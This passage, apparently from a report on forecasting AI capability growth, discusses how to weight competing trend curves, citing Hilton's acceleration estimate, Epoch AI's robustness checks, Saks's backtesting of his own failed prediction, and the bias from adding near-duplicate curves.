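Hilton explicitly set aside feedback from AI-assisted research when he criticised faster-than-exponential curves, so his 5 per cent shouldn't be treated as a cap on acceleration from every cause. METR's findings at Anthropic give some reason to use a higher figure.

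Testing forecasts gives a less subjective basis for weights. Epoch AI checked whether its ranking of eight curves changed when it removed a single observation or a block of data. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. This can eliminate poor candidates, but Epoch AI calls the technique approximate, and a curve's share of wins isn't the probability that the curve is right. Epoch AI's main forecasts also covered only six months.

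As another check, Saks proposes reconstructing old forecasts using only the information available at the time and scoring them against what happened next, which would show how wide the ranges should have been. He tested his own judgement by predicting that his method would widen one prominent forecast's range by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, and he reported the failure. This is a useful precedent for setting weights, which are easy to adjust after seeing the answer.

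Weights should also not depend on how many versions of an idea the forecaster includes. If the forecaster adds two more accelerating curves that pass 2,000 hours within three years to the four forecasts, and keeps equal weights, the probability of passing 2,000 hours in that time rises from one-half to two-thirds without any new evidence. To avoid this, the forecaster can first use the history of comparable trends and knowledge of the drivers to divide the weight among slower, steady and faster growth, and then divide each share among particular curves.
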